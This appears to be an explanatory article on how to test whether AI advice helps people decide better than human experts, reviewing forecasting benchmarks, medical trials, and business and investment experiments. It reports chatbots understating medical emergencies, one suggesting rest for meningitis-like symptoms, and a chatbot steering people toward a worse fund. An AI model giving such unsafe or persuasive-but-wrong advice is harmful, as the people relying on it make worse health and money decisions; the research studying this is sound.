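Sixteen races in one group with a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as three independent questions. If a study has ten questions on each topic and a correlation of 0.2, it needs about 4,930 questions instead of the 1,760 given earlier.

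In the ForecastBench paper, for example, the 422 dataset scores for superforecasters came from little more than 100 questions, because the researchers asked each question for several dates. If riots in a country increase one month, they may well still be high the next. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their tests treat questions as independent and may therefore overstate the certainty of the results, but they doubt this matters much because the questions cover many subjects. A bootstrap that draws whole topics at random, with all their questions and dates, would show whether they are right.

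### Fixing the analysis in advance

Anyone who can choose the method after seeing the scores can usually find one that favours the conclusion they prefer. Even an innocent choice can change the result. When Kučinskas and colleagues switched from the Brier score to the Brier Index, their forecast of when AI would match superforecasters moved from March to May 2027 with no new data, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

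The date of the analysis also matters, because the institute updates the leaderboard every night. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By mid-April only one did, according to Good Judgment. Someone who checks repeatedly and stops at the first welcome result has a higher chance of a false positive than the stated error rate. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5 percent level, that chance is about 14 percent.

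Before collecting forecasts, researchers should therefore publish a plan that states:

- which AI system and which group of people they will compare, and how they will combine each side's forecasts
- which questions count, and how they will score missing answers
- the main measure, the equivalence margin and the number of questions
- how they will group related questions
- the date on which they will do the analysis

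The original ForecastBench rules filled a missing market forecast with the crowd's forecast, so an entrant that skipped every market question would have scored as well as the market. Dominus reports that the institute now fills missing forecasts with 50 percent and requires models to answer at least 95 percent of the questions to appear on the leaderboard.

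## Testing the advice on the people who receive it

Good advice can improve a decision only if the person receiving it asks for it, describes the problem well enough to get a relevant answer, understands the reply and judges whether to trust it, and grading finished answers tests none of these steps.

Experts and recipients can also judge the same answer differently. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' replies to the kind of questions patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. The ChatGPT replies that physicians considered more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Fifteen raters are too few to show how common this is, but a model that experts rate higher could still be the worse advisor for patients.

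### A trial with four groups

The direct test is a randomised trial with four groups. One gets advice from the AI, one from a human expert, one from both and one from neither. The researchers then score the decisions people in each group make.

The group with neither advisor should keep whatever it would normally use, such as a search engine. The group with both advisors shows whether the AI adds anything for people who already have an expert. The researchers should include everyone they assigned in the results, even people who never consulted their advisor, because one of the main ways advice fails is that people don't use it.

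Such a trial needs several human advisors, since the results would otherwise depend on one person's skill and manner. It also needs many recipients, about 1,560 in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 50 to 55 percent.

### How the more accurate advisor can help less

Suppose 100 people each face a yes-or-no decision, and 50 of them would decide correctly without help. An AI gives the right advice 90 percent of the time and a human expert 80 percent of the time, whether or not the person would have been right alone. People who already agree with the advice keep their answer. The rest trust the expert more than the AI.

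| | AI | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| People who would have been wrong and get correct advice | 45 | 40 |
| Share of them who follow it | 40% | 80% |
| Decisions corrected | 18 | 32 |
| People who would have been right and get wrong advice | 5 | 10 |
| Share of them who follow it | 20% | 50% |
| Decisions spoiled | 1 | 5 |
| Correct decisions in the end | 67 | 77 |

The expert is wrong twice as often as the AI, and people follow more of the expert's bad advice, yet they make ten more correct decisions. The AI would catch up only if people followed its correct advice 62 percent of the time. In general,

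change in correct decisions = G × a − H × b.

Here G is the number of people who would have been wrong and get correct advice, and a is the share of them who switch to it. H is the number who would have been right and get wrong advice, and b is the share of them who switch. Testing an advisor alone gives a good idea of G and H but no information about a and b.

### Doctors with and without GPT-4

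*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early trial of this kind, found that doctors gained little from a model that outscored them. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

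The median score was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for physicians without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95 percent interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 percent and scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Brodeur and colleagues later reused those physicians' scores as a baseline for o1-preview.

As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, this result rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one. Even the top of the range, 8 points, is only half of GPT-4's estimated lead, so most of that lead seems not to have carried over to the doctors' answers.

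The trial did not test why. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several versions, while the physicians got no training in writing prompts, and 29 of the 50 used such models less than once a month or had never used one. Those who used them more often gained 5 points from GPT-4, but the interval ran from −7 to 16, too wide to show whether experience helped. The answer sheet may also have favored the model, because it gave separate points for each finding and filling in every box takes a hurried doctor much longer than it takes a model.

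### Later trials with doctors and students

The same model helped more with a different task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians, half of them using GPT-4, decided what to do next for patients in five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The extra time may explain part of the gain. Brodeur and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone scored 42 percent on such cases and physicians without it scored 34 percent, so the assisted physicians came close to the model's own score.

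People who know less have more to gain from advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. On one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3 percent of the students with the model were right, and none of the students without it were. Nearly all the students had used language models before, which may also have helped.

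Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often doctors followed advice when it was right and when it was wrong. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

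The counts behind these percentages fit the formula above. The physicians were wrong at first in 215 of 736 decisions. CORA was right in 171 of those, and the physicians switched to its answer in 110. In 48 decisions the physicians were right and CORA was wrong, and they gave up the correct answer in 17 of them. They also abandoned a correct answer six times when CORA agreed with it. By these counts, CORA alone was right 87.5 percent of the time, so the assisted physicians still did worse than CORA. They would have been right 94 percent of the time if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or CORA had it.

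Citations seemed to make physicians trust both good and bad advice more. Physicians who thought a source supported CORA's answer adopted correct advice 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 34.0 percent when they saw no support. But when physicians had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA, compared with 23 of 25 where they saw no support. The citations may not have caused all of this, because a doctor who already finds an answer convincing may be more likely to see support for it. Showing citations to a randomly chosen half of the physicians would show how much the citations matter.

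The study also had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) controls for this by having physicians first diagnose five cases from their own knowledge, then reassess them with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Both groups get a second look, so the difference between them shows what the model adds.

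*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often ignore accurate advice and rely too much on inaccurate advice. The study found that combining independent judgments from people and AI gave more accurate results than offering the AI's judgment as advice. A hospital could read scans this way, but the method wouldn't work for a patient deciding whether to call an ambulance, because the patient has to make the final choice.

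### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Written cases leave out what happens to the patient afterwards. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an AI that commented on their notes during consultations. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often provide primary care in Kenya. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

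Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of the 4,654 in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI, but the interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The difference between the groups probably changed direction because they came from different mixes of clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group.

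The trial also measured whether the officers followed the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious kind of alert, and they considered 92 percent of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts thought only 28 percent of these choices were justified.

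Officers with the AI more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. How much this helped patients is unclear, because treatment failure was rare and the trial could detect only a fairly large change. Agweyu and colleagues report that measuring modest differences in rare events such as death or hospitalisation could take more than 100,000 patients. Scoring decisions needs far fewer patients, but a better plan in the notes is only indirect evidence of better health.

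### Members of the public with medical chatbots

Patients know less than clinicians, so they are less able to check an answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. The participants chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

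The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
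| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | Not significantly different from people using the models |

People using AI models were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, even though the models alone were right almost every time. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives the control group's figure as 47 percent.

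The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, well below their scores when tested alone, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added more later in only 7 of those 16.

The larger loss came after the models replied. A relevant condition came up in about 69 percent of conversations on average, but fewer than 35 percent of the final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

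The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces two of the conversations. One person told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and it suggested resting in a dark room. Another described much the same symptoms but added that the headache had started suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o sent that person to the emergency room. Sudden onset is an important warning sign, so GPT-4o had some reason to answer differently, although Bean described such changes in wording as very small. It should have asked the first person how the headache had started, as a doctor would.

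Simulated patients were a poor substitute for real people. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than people did. The simulated patients also did well in different scenarios than people did.

Ethan Goh, who led the GPT-4 trial with physicians, told the newspaper that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up case. The participants also received only £2.25 each, which gave them little reason to persist. Both are good reasons to doubt the exact scores, but they explain less of the gap between the groups, because the control group had the same scenarios and pay. Low effort may still harm a long conversation more than a quick search.

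### Whether newer models would do better

Data collection ended in October 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had since retired the model in the study, and that its current models were significantly better at health questions and roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but consider it unclear whether people using those models would also do better.

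Tests of later models give some support to this caution. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement with newer ones. The best, o1-mini, was right 74 percent of the time. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that it understated the urgency of 52 percent of emergencies, although it recognised classic ones such as stroke.

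More follow-up questions may not help if people miss them. *CARE-Bench* (2026) includes an answer about dizziness that ChatGPT-5.5 gave in May 2026. The model was right to ask the user for a particular piece of information next, but it did so only at the end of the reply, where someone who felt dizzy could easily overlook the request.

None of these tests involved people acting on the advice. Some of the models are also old, so the 2024 scores shouldn't be read as scores for current chatbots. But a better model score doesn't show that the gap between models and their users has closed.

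A larger trial in China used somewhat newer models. According to the registry record copied by Syfrah (2025), it aimed to recruit 6,360 adults and randomly assigned them to DeepSeek or a search engine. Participants first answered without help, so the researchers could measure how much each tool changed their answers. The record lists the trial as completed in July 2025 but includes no results. The researchers planned to exclude participants who finished in under three minutes in the search group, but under six minutes in the DeepSeek group. The stricter limit may remove more careless participants from the DeepSeek group and so make DeepSeek look more helpful.

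### Business advice

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and four colleagues tested AI advice on real businesses. In a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, they gave some an AI mentor based on GPT-4 through WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide.

The working paper reported no average effect on business performance. However, entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the trial did about 15 percent better with the AI mentor, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse. Both groups asked for advice, but the weaker performers asked about harder problems. If the groups were equal in size, these effects would average to a gain of only 3.5 percent, which is easy to miss when small businesses' earnings vary so much.

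The split matters to anyone who plans to offer an AI mentor to struggling businesses, because those may be the businesses it harms. Another trial needs to confirm the split, since results for subgroups are less certain than results for the whole sample. This trial also can't show whether the AI was better or worse than a human mentor, because no participants were given a human mentor.

A newer trial concerns training more than advice. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI*, Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had students on summer entrepreneurship courses practise business situations with simulated colleagues. These students wrote business plans that scored significantly higher than those of students with standard AI tools. Both groups had AI, so the trial shows that how students use it can matter, but it did not follow any business. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship*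 (2026), a review, describes the wider evidence as scattered, with both benefits and harms.

### Experiments that include a human advisor

A general literature search in December 2026 found only two experiments that gave people advice from either an AI or a human and measured how it affected their decisions, one about investment and the other about fake news. Neither concerned medicine, law or forecasting, although a search aimed at law or forecasting might find more. Studies of how people react to advice are easier to find. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes two on health and money.

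In the investment experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. Human advisors with a financial incentive also moved people toward the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

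People here followed the AI more than the humans, unlike in the invented example. That helped them only when the AI was right, and bad advice from a less persuasive human would do less damage. If good advice adds 20 points and bad advice takes away 30, a chatbot has to recommend the better fund more than 60 percent of the time to help people on average.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate how much of a partly machine-written news article a human had written. The students received advice from GPT-4, other students or linguistic experts. They relied more on the experts than on their peers. They also relied more on GPT-4 than on their peers when the older model GPT-2 had written the machine's part. This greater reliance does not show that the students' estimates improved.

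Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, gave customers of a European savings bank investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI with a human banker who had the final say. Involving the banker did not make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it. No group received advice from a banker alone, so the experiment measures the value of adding a banker to the AI but does not compare the two.

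### Whether people know the source

Customers may have followed the joint advice because of what it said or because a person endorsed it. Researchers can separate these effects by varying the text and the label independently. The figures in this invented example are the percentages of people who decide correctly.

| | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the advice | 60% | 70% |
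| Human expert wrote the advice | 55% | 65% |

The AI's text scores 5 points higher under either label, but the human label adds 10 points, so with honest labels the human expert scores 65 and the AI 60. To test which text is more useful, a trial should hide the source from everyone. To test what would happen in a clinic, it should use honest labels, because patients there would usually know who was advising them. False labels deceive participants, so researchers who use them need ethical approval and should tell participants the truth afterwards.

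A fair test measures what people do with advice as well as what they say they would do. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separated people who only evaluated advice from people who had to decide whether to follow it. Human advice had a strong advantage among those who had to decide. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that people said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's, but most of that evidence concerns intentions, and behaviour may differ. In the fund experiment, the chatbot was just as persuasive when people learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

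### Access, follow-up questions and responsibility

A chatbot can answer at three in the morning, while a specialist may have no appointment for a month. A trial that gives patients immediate access to either one measures the quality of the advice but removes one of the AI's main practical advantages. A health service choosing between the two should keep the normal waiting times in its trial and count what happens to patients while they wait.

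An expert or chatbot limited to one written reply can't find out what the patient forgot to mention, so a test of ability should let both ask follow-up questions or neither. In a test of normal service, the expert can examine the patient or phone the next day, and the chatbot can answer as many questions as the patient wants to ask.

Responsibility also affects the advice and how people use it. A doctor who may have to answer for a mistake could be more careful, or send too many people to hospital to be safe. In the Kenyan clinics, the officers could accept, change or ignore the AI's suggestions. A patient alone with a chatbot has no clinician to catch a mistake and may be the only person who suffers from it. Researchers should therefore report who made the final decision, who was answerable for it and whether anyone checked on the recipient later. They should also count dangerous errors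 separately, because an advisor that improves the average decision may still send a few people home with an emergency.
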